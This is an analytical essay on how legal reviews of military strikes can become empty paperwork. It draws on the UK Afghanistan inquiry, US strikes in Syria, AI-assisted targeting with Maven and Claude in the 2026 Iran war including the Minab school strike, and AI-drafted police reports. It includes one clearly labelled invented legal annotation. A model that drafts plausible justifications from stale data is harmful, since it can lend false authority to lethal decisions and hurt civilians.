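The reviewers wrote a 14-page assessment, much longer than usual, and concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* explains that they found "hostile intent" because the men had not heeded warning shots fired by the aircraft only seconds before the strike. The coalition already had reason to doubt that inference. In its study of the earlier files, Airwars found that warning shots at fuel trucks in Syria had rarely worked as intended. Some civilian drivers swerved to avoid the fire, and others left their trucks but soon came back.

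The reviewers also objected four times that photographs from NPR, Airwars and social media lacked metadata, the embedded information that can show when and where a picture was taken. Airwars had not found that objection in the 1,300 earlier assessments or in 93 requests for further information that the coalition sent it in 2016 and 2017. The question was legitimate, because metadata can help expose a false or misdated photograph. But Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp strip it out automatically, so rejecting photographs that lack it would exclude most pictures from a war zone, genuine or not.

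It is unclear whether the reviewers were applying a new policy. The military did not mention metadata in a request it sent Airwars in 2020, and it later accepted the allegation in question. A longer review can still depend on a reason that fails the transfer test, and 14 pages may make such a reason look more considered than a single sentence in a press release would.

The old wording also remained in use after the plan was announced. In November 2023, CJTF-OIR's *CJTFOIR Periodic CIVCAS Report* (2023) rejected 16 allegations "after a thorough review of the facts and circumstances", the same introduction the headquarters had used in December 2016. The report describes in plain and specific terms an injury that the coalition did accept, stating that glass fragments from a device used to force an entry had wounded a civilian and that the soldiers provided medical care and transport.

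## When a legal review is only a signature

Many of the coalition's assessments in Iraq and Syria end with a page for the lawyer and a page for the commander. A signature on either page shows who accepted the document, but not whether that person read it, could have found anything wrong with it, or was free to send it back.

A review is real if it could have ended in a refusal. That requires four conditions:

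- **Time to read.** The reviewer has long enough to take in the file and to think about what is missing from it.
- **Information beyond the draft.** The reviewer can compare the draft with something its author did not write or select, such as video, photographs, a witness or earlier reports.
- **Authority to refuse.** The reviewer can stop the strike or reject the report, or can take the matter to someone who will, without ruining a career.
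- **Some record of refusals.** The files show that reviewers have sometimes said no.

Even a conscientious reviewer is unlikely to stop anything without enough time, information or authority. A record of refusals gives outsiders evidence that the reviewer examines the files. Without one, they cannot tell whether the reviewer found every file in order or never looked.

### The repeated accounts from Helmand

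The fullest public evidence about how reviewers behave comes from the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, which is examining whether British special forces unlawfully killed people on night raids between mid-2010 and mid-2013. Lawyers for the families count at least 80 suspicious deaths. Overton reported that the inquiry had not published its findings by September 2026, and the allegations remain unproven. The raids were meant to detain suspects, and the soldiers justified the shootings as self-defence, so the documents contain little about proportionality, but they do show how officers handled written justifications they found hard to believe.

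Many of the reports say that soldiers called the occupants out of a compound, detained the men, sent one back inside to help clear the building, and shot him when he reached for a hidden weapon. *Who Dares, Kills?* (Reid 2025), a study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, quotes a staff officer's email about a raid on 16 February 2011 in which four men died, one of whom had supposedly taken a grenade from behind a curtain. The officer wrote that this was "the 8th time this has happened" and added, "You couldn't MAKE IT UP!" Two days earlier, according to AOAV's *who knew what when preventable deaths and passing the buck*, a lieutenant colonel had suggested in an email that sending men back inside might be a way to create legal grounds for shooting them.

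The assistant chief of staff for operations at special forces headquarters in London, whom the inquiry calls N1466 to protect his identity, had similar doubts. In *Witness Statement*, N1466 (2024) explains that a detainee would have been surrounded by armed soldiers, and that a grenade takes time to explode and is a poor choice in a country where rifles were common. Suspects also knew that they would probably be released after 96 hours if they surrendered. In most operations during the period, the soldiers reported more people killed than weapons found. At one briefing, staff read out a ratio of nine dead to three weapons.

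There is an innocent explanation for some of the repetition. N1788, the officer who managed Afghan operations under N1466, had used the same tactic himself. In *Witness Statement*, N1788 (2024) says that men originally went back in with their hands restrained, but later went in unrestrained and did more of the searching. That would have given them more chances to pick up a weapon. He also thought insurgents might have learned to exploit the change. His explanation accounts for more attempts, but not for why they always failed. N1466 saw no report of a British casualty in these operations.

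### Time to read

N1466 received nearly every report from British special forces around the world, all on the same day each week. Afghanistan took up less than a quarter of his time, according to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1466's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2*. He raised the nine-to-three ratio with the commander in Afghanistan in February 2011, but another crisis then occupied the headquarters for about a month.

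In a 2015 statement to the military police, N1466 said he had kept close watch on the reports during the following months. He told the inquiry that this was not really true, because he had been too busy. The police had written the statement in their own words. When he pointed out small errors, they told him that corrections would mean a delay and another meeting, so he signed it unchanged, even though he distrusted other people's paperwork.

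The pattern became clear only when somebody had time to read the reports together. On 4 April, N1466 asked two officers to review them and count the doubtful cases. They finished on 7 April, and N1466 found the result "absolutely crystal clear". One of the officers emailed the findings at 16:45 that day, and the headquarters' legal adviser sent his advice at 17:53. The adviser had at most 68 minutes with the completed findings, although he already knew of the concerns and had asked about the tactic three days earlier.

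In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

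If the officers' account is right, what they checked matters even more than how long they took. Checking a person's sex can reveal that the system marked a woman by mistake, but not that it marked the wrong man. However, the account is about intelligence officers confirming a target, and doesn't show how long lawyers spent on the strike that followed.

When a force strikes many targets, its lawyers may have little time to review each one. Suppose it plans to hit 1,000 targets in a day, about as many as US forces reported striking on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours. That would require fourteen lawyers working twelve-hour shifts without a break. At 20 seconds per target, one lawyer could finish in under six hours.

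| Review of 1,000 targets | Hours of work | Lawyers on twelve-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes each | 167 | 14 |
| Ten minutes each, but an hour for one in ten | 250 | 21 |
| Two minutes for 800 reviewed earlier, ten minutes for 200 new ones | 60 | 5 |
| Twenty seconds each | 5.6 | 1 |

The row with 800 earlier reviews accounts for a fair objection to this arithmetic, which is that lawyers may have reviewed some targets in advance. Staff may have prepared a file on an air-defence radar months before a war, and a lawyer may have spent an afternoon on it. On the day of the strike, the lawyer needs only to check whether anything has changed. A quick approval can be proper, provided the earlier review is on file and somebody has looked for changes, such as families sheltering in a nearby building.

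One approval can also properly cover a class of targets. A commander might authorise attacks on all rocket launchers in an empty stretch of desert, because the reason is the same for each. But the approval covers only the considerations that apply to every launcher. If one is parked beside a clinic, somebody still has to consider the risk to the patients. A class approval is even weaker when membership of the class is uncertain, as with a list of people where one in ten does not belong.

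### Information beyond the draft

N1788 told the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan that the operational reports were "void of the detail required to fully understand what was going on". The people who wrote them had not been on the raids, according to the inquiry's *Summary of N1788's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2*. Officers in London could still find reasons to doubt a report by comparing it with others, but they needed evidence from outside the reports to find out what had happened.

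Some of the evidence was in the files. N1466 had read abridged reports in 2011 and first saw the attached photographs when the military police showed them to him in 2018. The rifles in one set had folded stocks, which would have made them harder to use in a firefight, and one had its sling wrapped over the sights and grip. The report mentioned "issued Taliban jackets", which implied a uniform, but N1466 thought the jackets were not the same make. Reid describes a similar discrepancy in the records of a raid on 9 February 2011. The soldiers reported that a man had come out of a guest house with a weapon, but their photographs showed all the bodies inside the main house.

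On 8 April the director of special forces ordered a review of the tactic. N1788 flew to Afghanistan and interviewed members of the British unit, officers of its Afghan partner unit and interpreters. The Afghans told him that violent resistance in front of a man's wife and children did not fit their culture. He included this information, which the reports lacked, in the review.

But he was looking into whether the tactic worked, and did not treat the shootings as possible crimes. Counsel to the inquiry asked whether he had considered that soldiers might be manufacturing self-defence. He said he had not, because there was no evidence of it, and agreed that there was no evidence because nobody in the unit had said so. Soldiers who were inventing their accounts would have been unlikely to tell a visiting officer.

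N1788 also lacked information that his superiors had. An officer had reported hearing from a member of the SAS that soldiers on raids killed "all fighting age males" regardless of the threat they posed, including some the soldiers had restrained. On 7 April, N1466 passed the allegation to the director in an email marked for the director alone. N1788 says he did not see it and that nobody mentioned unlawful killing to him. Another officer remembers N1788 raising "the M word", meaning murder, during the review, which N1788 firmly denies. If N1788 is right, the headquarters sent him to examine the reports without telling him the main reason to disbelieve them.

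### Authority to refuse

Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, a commanding officer must tell the service police about an allegation or circumstances suggesting that someone may have committed a serious offence, even if the officer does not believe that anyone did.

According to N1466, the legal adviser accepted in an email of 7 April that the similar accounts and the growing doubts about them, taken together, would lead a reasonable person to conclude that offences may have been committed. The adviser then suggested that the problem lay in the tactic. N1466 could not see how this followed, because if the reports were false, changing the tactic would not make them true.

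N1788 offered the inquiry a more charitable reading. Soldiers had a duty to protect a man in their custody, and they might breach that duty by putting him where he could reach a weapon, even if they shot him in genuine self-defence. This reading would connect the tactic with a possible offence, but it is harder to reconcile with the offences the adviser listed, which included murder and manslaughter. It also would not remove the need to consider telling the police.

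The legal adviser could only advise, and N1466 was a staff officer outside the chain of command. N1466 could have gone to the military police himself and regrets that he did not. He told the inquiry that changing a few words in an annual appraisal could decide whether an officer was promoted, and that reporting against the director's wishes without the adviser's support would have harmed his career. In 2015, after receiving further reports, he did go to the head of the army's military police.

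The need for a commander's signature also influenced how the review was drafted. N1788 wrote it, but the commander of special forces in Afghanistan signed it, and the raids had taken place under that officer's command. N1788 thought the unit had lost control of its detainees, but the review does not use that phrase and instead describes a change of tactics that had allowed insurgents to respond. When asked about this, N1788 said he had not meant to obscure anything, but had been careful with his language and needed the commander's "buy-in".

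The director had the authority the others lacked, but he did not refer the matter to the police. According to Prospect's *A failed military police investigation?* (2026), he instead signed a prepared document saying he agreed with legal advice that the use of force was lawful. The notes recording the allegation were then locked away, and Reid reports that the military police did not learn of them for another four years.

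The evidence does not quite support calling this a rubber stamp, though it looks like one. N1466 describes the director as a meticulous reader who had moved a weekly briefing to give himself longer with the reports. The director knew about the ratios and the allegation, and he could have refused to sign. N1466 believes that the director knew what was happening and meant the review of the tactic as a warning to the unit. That is one subordinate's inference, and the inquiry has yet to decide what the director knew. But if N1466 is right, the director signed deliberately, and calling the signature a formality would understate his responsibility.

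The director could change a draft when he wanted to. Staff prepared a letter for him in response to the review, and it mentioned custody in only one line. The version he sent on 28 April was cut to one page and put custody first, stating that people held at gunpoint were in the unit's custody and that the law of armed conflict required soldiers to protect them. He had actually reviewed the text before signing it, although the letter still treated the deaths as a failure of care.

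In February 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the most senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want military lawyers to be "roadblocks". In September 2025, the Pentagon approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges. The dismissals could make lawyers more reluctant to object, and the transfers could leave the remaining lawyers less time for each file. Neither is evidence that any particular strike received a worse review. A defense secretary may reasonably want lawyers to help commanders find lawful options, but those lawyers must still be able to say when there are none.

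### When self-defence removes the reviewer

Some strikes go ahead without most of the usual review. The New York Times reported in November and December 2021 on a US special operations task force in Syria and its strike cell, Talon Anvil, which chose targets around the clock from 2014 to 2019. Analysts and lawyers normally checked a proposed strike, and commanders sometimes refused permission. Troops who claimed to be in imminent danger could skip much of this process and call in aircraft directly. An Air Force officer who had reviewed the task force's strikes told the newspaper that by late 2018 about 80% of them were labelled self-defence, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front line.

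The label may have been accurate, since the US rules also covered the defence of allied Syrian fighters, who were in close combat. An exception also makes sense when a delay could get people killed. But an exception that covers four-fifths of strikes has become the normal procedure, and the ordinary review applies mainly to the rest.

The March 2019 strike at Baghuz was one of those the task force called in as self-defence. Afterwards, someone typed that the bombs had hit "50 women and children". An Air Force lawyer at the operations centre in Qatar reported it as a possible war crime and pressed for an investigation, without success. He had the information to object, but the bombs had already fallen and he could not compel anyone to investigate.

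General Michael Garrett re-examined the strike after the newspaper's report. In May 2022 he concluded that the ground commander had not violated the law of war or the rules of engagement, and that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians. He also found that the military had missed reporting deadlines and handled the original inquiry poorly. These findings are compatible because an honest mistake can be lawful, but late and incomplete paperwork makes it harder to establish what the commander had reason to believe.

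Even if the targeting process was sound, as the Pentagon's inspector general judged in 2021, it could protect civilians only in the strikes that went through it. To assess the task force, an evaluator would have to examine the self-defence strikes separately and check how often anyone had been in imminent danger.

### A record of refusals

Refusals are hard to find in the British material, perhaps partly because staff repaired weak reports before anyone had to reject them. In a BBC interview that Reid quotes, a former soldier said that if a shooting looked like a breach of the rules, a legal adviser or staff officer would phone and help to "clarify" the language. The caller might ask whether the soldier remembered someone making a sudden move. This is one man's account, but it resembles what the Australian inquiry found about legal officers and reports. A file corrected this way contains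 an acceptable report and no sign that it replaced a weaker one.

Outside complaints could receive a stock answer. In May 2011 an organisation alleged that a man had been handcuffed, led into a room and later found dead. The legal adviser proposed replying with "a bit more than the usual 'it's not true'", and was concerned that the complaint might otherwise lead to pressure for a police investigation. N1788 thought the wording was cavalier but did not believe the adviser was hiding anything.

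Reviewers who never refuse a proposal may still be careful, because planners learn what a lawyer will reject and stop proposing it, and staff may drop a bad target after a conversation. But a long run of approvals needs an explanation like these. If 5% of proposals had a serious fault, independently of one another, and a reviewer caught every fault, the chance of 100 approvals in a row would be about 0.6%. A useful record would therefore include proposals that staff withdrew or changed after a lawyer questioned them, with the earlier drafts attached.

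The clearest refusals came from people who had no formal part in the legal review. The New York Times reported that pilots over Syria sometimes declined to bomb targets that Talon Anvil had chosen in crowded areas. In Afghanistan, N1788 noted at the time that the partner unit "refused to soldier" with the British in December 2010, February 2011 and April 2011. In his review, he recorded informal recollections of five to ten withdrawals of support, only two of which had lasted long enough to stop an operation. The Afghans had often been kept away from the buildings where the shootings happened, and they objected to deaths that they had not seen and that nobody had properly explained to them.

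## What is known about language models in targeting paperwork

The British, Australian and coalition reports predate those forces' use of language models. In 2026 the United States fought an air campaign against Iran with a language model built into its main targeting system. Within a week, writers claimed that the software assessed the legal case for a strike, or even wrote it. There is good evidence that planners used the model. The evidence that it did this legal work is much weaker, and the claim grew as people repeated it.

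### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began the campaign on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. US planners used the Maven Smart System, a program that the data analytics company Palantir built for the Pentagon.

The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The program puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible target. The user can then select it, compare the aircraft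 and weapons within reach, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. The assessment that CSIS quotes does not give the number of lawyers in either group.

Maven does most of this without a language model. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, came later, after Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Palantir's documents describe tools that let Maven users ask a language model about documents they upload, set up assistants with access to a unit's information, and build functions that use a model. Palantir's documents don't show how planners used these tools during the war.

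Evidence about the use of language models in the Iran war comes mostly from anonymous officials. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that cites three people familiar with Maven. They said Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was helping planners find and rank targets in real time. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

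Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* treats Claude as an add-on to Maven because Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than language models. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other models and simplifies the operator's work but does not directly recommend targets. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

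These accounts may be compatible. If a planner asks which air-defence sites near the coast are still active, Claude could pass the question to other models and databases, collect the answers and present a list. One observer might say that Claude had identified the targets, and another that it had only fetched them. Whichever description is used, the order and wording of the list could influence the planner's choice if the planner sees only the list. Nobody has published a log that shows how Claude handled a real request.

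Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that an Anthropic official worried most that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. Anthropic also could not see how the military was using Claude, and learned only afterwards that planners had used it for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela.

### The order to replace Claude

Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration announced that it would ban Anthropic's products from government systems, with six months to phase them out. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon put Claude to "any lawful use" because it wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in their Pentagon work. A federal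 appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models for classified networks. In spring 2026 it was unclear which of these models, if any, would be available in Maven. CSIS quotes the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, saying he could not easily "just turn on a few other models". The six months ran out at the end of August. There is no public confirmation of which model Maven's users have had since then.

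### How the claim about legal reasons grew

The claim that Palantir's system evaluates the legal grounds for strikes appears to have started in the Guardian. In the first days of the war, The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarised reports by the Guardian and the Washington Post. It attributed the account of suggested targets, their coordinates and their order of priority to the Post, and cited the Guardian for the statement that Palantir's system recommends weapons and "uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike".

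Three later accounts changed that statement. The World Socialist Web Site published Blake's (2026) *Claude AI has selected over 1,000 targets in the US-Israeli war* on 5 March, and Military Times published Livingstone's (2026) *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* on 24 March. The third, *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, is by Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group.

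| Account | What does the legal work | What the work is | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Palantir's system | Evaluating the legal grounds for a strike | The Guardian |
| Blake | Claude | Producing "automated legal justifications" | The Washington Post |
| Livingstone | Claude | Drafting a legal justification for each strike | None |
| Drone Wars UK | Maven | Drafting a legal justification for each strike | Military Times |

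Blake probably credited the wrong newspaper. Responsible Statecraft also summarised the Post's report, and lists the same targets, coordinates and priorities without any legal reasons. Blake also merged two figures, writing that Claude generated about 1,000 targets, when the Post had reported that Maven suggested hundreds and US forces struck about 1,000.

Livingstone's article, which Air Force Times also carried, credits the Post for its figures but names no source for the legal claim. The Drone Wars UK reference therefore leads back to an unsourced sentence in Military Times. None of the three accounts offers evidence of its own, though together they can look like three confirmations.

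In computer science, "automated reasoning" usually means software that derives conclusions from fixed rules, with or without a language model. Such software could check whether a target is on a no-strike list or lacks a required approval. An evaluation, unlike a justification, can also go against a strike. A result on a planner's screen becomes a legal annotation only if someone enters it in the strike record. The Guardian may have used "automated reasoning" loosely, so its wording does not establish how the function works, but it does not support the claim that Claude wrote a legal reason for every strike.

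### What Palantir and the Pentagon have shown

No known statement by Palantir or the Pentagon confirms even the Guardian's version. Palantir's documents list six basic capabilities for Maven, including target management, computer vision and generative AI. None is legal review of strikes, but the list is not exhaustive, so Maven could still have this function. The closest item is a tool that staff use to decide what intelligence they may share with allies, and it includes a library of policies that they search with a language model. This is legal paperwork, but it concerns who may see a document, not whether an attack is lawful.

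Palantir demonstrated its AI platform for defence customers in 2023. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* reports that the company said the platform would process classified data "ethically and legally" but did not explain how. The company also promised a secure digital record of each operation, to reduce legal risk. That record could show who approved a strike and when, but it might not show why.

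*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials have said Maven helped them identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares ways to strike a target by time, distance and fuel. In May 2026 Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Janes that a military could automate targeting as far as it wished within legal bounds. She was describing a limit on what customers may do with the software, not saying that the software assesses strikes.

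The US Air Force has, however, paid for work on automated legal review. VISIMO (2022), an AI company in Pittsburgh, announced that it and the military academy at West Point had won an award to develop a legal assistant for decisions on the use of force. In Federal News Network's *Military legal advisors are about to get a boost from artificial intelligence*, the company's vice president, Alex Heit, described training an AI on targeting packages, which are often slide decks, so that it could "do legal reviews". The tool would mark a step as lawful and leave the decision to a person. Heit said it might prevent mistakes such as the bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital, which Heit attributed to wrong coordinates. The award paid for a proof of concept, and there is no public sign that any unit has used the tool in operations.

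### Whether military lawyers draft with language models

US military lawyers may use language models for some of their work. DeLaCerda's *Large Language Models*, an article for Air Force lawyers that does not discuss strike reviews, sets out the rules as of mid-2025. Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, had to stay on approved systems. The services were already experimenting with their own systems, such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. Lawyers also had to keep a client's information from other users of the same system, since prosecutors and defence counsel in one case might both use it. The Navy advised against using commercial models for any operational purpose. DeLaCerda thought that avoiding language models might be most prudent in many cases, but did not expect lawyers to avoid them for long.

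One of its warnings still applies to them. A lawyer can remove sensitive details before giving a case to a model, but this makes the model's draft less useful. In a strike file, those details include the sources, the location and what the drone crew saw. Without them, the reasons in the draft would start out as boilerplate.

In January 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps message *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE* made GenAI.mil, a Pentagon service, the Corps' standard generative AI platform. According to Semper Admin Portal's guide to the new rules, *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, Marines may enter controlled unclassified information but not classified information. They also had to stop using NIPRGPT and to verify a model's output before putting it in an official product. Most strike files are classified, so a lawyer could not properly paste them into GenAI.mil.

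Other known projects also involve office and courtroom work. According to AFCEA's *U.S. Central Command Employs Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence*, Central Command previously used language models for writing code, processing documents for disclosure and general administration. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force invited companies to propose AI tools for its lawyers. The call, *Leveraging AI/ML for Optimizing JAG Data, Decision Making, and Military Justice Outcomes* (2026), covers military justice, contracting and civil support.

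A lawyer would therefore need a classified system to draft a strike review with a model. Maven is one, and its tool for questioning uploaded documents could presumably produce a draft. But nobody has shown that a lawyer used it that way, and no rules for doing so are public. In Defense One's outline of the planning process, a lawyer still advises the commander after specialists have matched weapons to targets and before staff write the war plan. The outline does not cover how the lawyer prepares that advice. No model-drafted annotation from a real operation is known to be public.

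### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with at least one Tomahawk cruise missile. The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Its building had once been inside the base, but satellite images examined by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

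Reports of the death toll differ. In March, UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people had died, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Since 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, somebody may have confused the two. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A Bloomberg investigation in September reported that at least 123 children had died.

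The military's information about the building was years out of date. Sources briefed on the early findings told CNN that Central Command had taken the coordinates from old intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had never recorded the school. The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials had thought the building was an arms depot. A person familiar with the strike told the paper there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

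Intelligence officers are supposed to catch this kind of error by checking the agency's older data against recent imagery, according to The New York Times (2026), which adds that Iran's navy had not been one of the agency's priorities. The New Arab's later article *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts that three sources told CNN the software for developing targets had shown repeated alerts to verify the old intelligence again, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". A later article in The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

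If staff saw the alerts and ignored them to save time, it becomes much harder to argue that another check was not feasible.

The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the subsequent delay was needed because the failures went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October. By then, the UN mission had said there were grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

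Its conclusions are known only through Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the officials' list of contributing causes as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, though the headline mentions only AI. According to Air Force Times, Politico reported that the staff cuts had shrunk Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

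Sources disagree about how far software was responsible for the school strike in Iran. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Both accounts could be right if people left an old entry in a database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved it without checking. But Maven contains many kinds of software, so a recommendation by Maven is not evidence of one by Claude. No published source shows that a language model chose the school or drafted any of the paperwork for the strike.

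### A sound paragraph about the wrong building

The Pentagon has not released the legal annotation for the Minab strike, so it could have been a stock line or a careful review. The following invented annotation is for a similar strike, in which the database still lists a school as a military store:

> "The target is a storage building inside the perimeter of a naval base. Boats from the base have attacked two tankers this month, and the building holds their missiles. Destroying it should prevent further attacks for at least a week. The nearest civilian building on file is 300 metres away, and the weapon's effects should not reach it. We expect no civilian deaths. The expected harm is not excessive."

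The law in this paragraph is correct, and the reasoning follows from the facts given. It concerns one particular building, and a reviewer could check the distance and the attacks on the tankers. If the database were right, the strike would probably be lawful.

The weakness shows only under the change test. The writer relied on the database entry, so a change to the building would not have altered the paragraph unless someone updated the entry. The building had changed from a store to a school, but nobody had updated the entry, so the paragraph stayed the same.

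A lawyer who reads the paragraph for legal errors will find none, and a language model working from the same entry could write it as easily as a lawyer. To find the mistake, someone has to check the entry against another source, such as a recent photograph or the school's website. That takes time, which is scarce when a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day. Requiring the annotation to say when someone last checked the entry against imagery would help, because a superior would then see that the information was ten years old. But in the Minab case, alerts reportedly gave staff much the same warning, so a date would protect the school only if an old one stopped the strike until someone had checked again.

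## The argument that model drafting would make empty reasons worse

Critics of model drafting expect language models to produce many more paragraphs like the invented one about the naval base, and readers to find them harder to doubt than "all feasible precautions taken". The argument has five premises, some with much better evidence than others. There are no real model-drafted annotations to study, so the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from police officers, some of whom have drafted reports with language models since 2024.

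### From a target file to a draft

A tool for drafting legal annotations would probably work like the drafting products police use. For example, an officer might need an annotation for a strike on a workshop where analysts believe an armed group repairs its drones.

1. The software collects the entries on the workshop from the target database, including its location, its category, the casualty estimate and the analysts' notes.
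2. It searches old files for a few annotations on similar targets, which will serve as examples.
3. It combines these with standing instructions, which the software's makers wrote and the officer may never see, and with the officer's own request. The combined text is the prompt.
4. The model writes the draft one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking tokens that its training makes probable after all the text so far.
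5. The officer reads the draft, edits it and signs it.

The text can become inaccurate at each step. The database entry may be out of date. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said that rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that some records went years without review. The model receives what a drone crew saw only if somebody typed it into the file or other software described the video. The model may also copy content as well as form from an old annotation. If the annotation mentions that workers leave at dusk, the draft may say the same of a workshop that runs all night.

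A model may also invent details to fill gaps in the file. If most past annotations give the hours of observation, the model is likely to write a number of hours even when nobody recorded one. Axon's *Draft One*, a product card for the best-known police drafting tool, says that "creativity is turned off" to prevent embellishment. This probably refers to a setting that makes the model pick the most likely token nearly every time. Drafts then vary less, but the most likely word can still be false. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for people who work in criminal justice, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer gives the example of a model that writes "blue" on a 51% probability when the thing was another colour.

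The officer who signs can correct the draft only from what they know or look up. Someone who watched the video may notice that the hours are wrong, but a lawyer who joins at the last step has little information except the draft and the same database.

### How Draft One makes a police report

The closest working example is Draft One, which the American company Axon sells to police departments that use its body cameras. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an officer selects one or more recordings, which the software has already transcribed. The officer enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of up to 800 words. The officer can also type or dictate extra details. A language model then writes a narrative, by default in the first person.

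Draft One's model uses a recording's audio but not its video, so the draft will omit a knife that nobody mentions aloud unless the officer adds it. Axon advises officers to describe what they see as they go. Where the transcript lacks something, the draft contains a bracketed INSERT statement, and the software blocks submission until the officer has dealt with it. Departments can switch on two more safeguards. One plants absurd errors in the draft, such as a reference to a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must remove. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words, although moving words around counts as a change. The officer then types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report. By default, officers cannot use Draft One for felonies or after an arrest.

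Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that colleagues testing Draft One spent 82% less time on reports. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and timed 755 reports from opening to submission. They found no significant difference, though a few reports that stayed open for a very long time made the main estimate imprecise. When the slowest 5% were excluded, reports with Draft One took about three minutes longer, with a margin of error from roughly four minutes shorter to ten minutes longer, whereas an 82% reduction would have made them nearly 40 minutes shorter.

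Some officers thought the tool had saved them time when it had not. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) followed up with the officers for *Writing at the speed of hype*, and Ian Adams told RTI International that about half reported a time saving. This weakens Axon's own evidence, because *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by Axon staff, bases its figure of 22 minutes saved per report, or 42%, on what users said.

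Editing explains part of the Manchester result. Officers removed irrelevant material, corrected inaccuracies and added important missing facts, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*. Draft One also did not do the data entry that makes up much of the work on a report, and many officers already used templates. Techdirt reports that the police in Manchester and in Anchorage, Alaska, both dropped the product in 2024.

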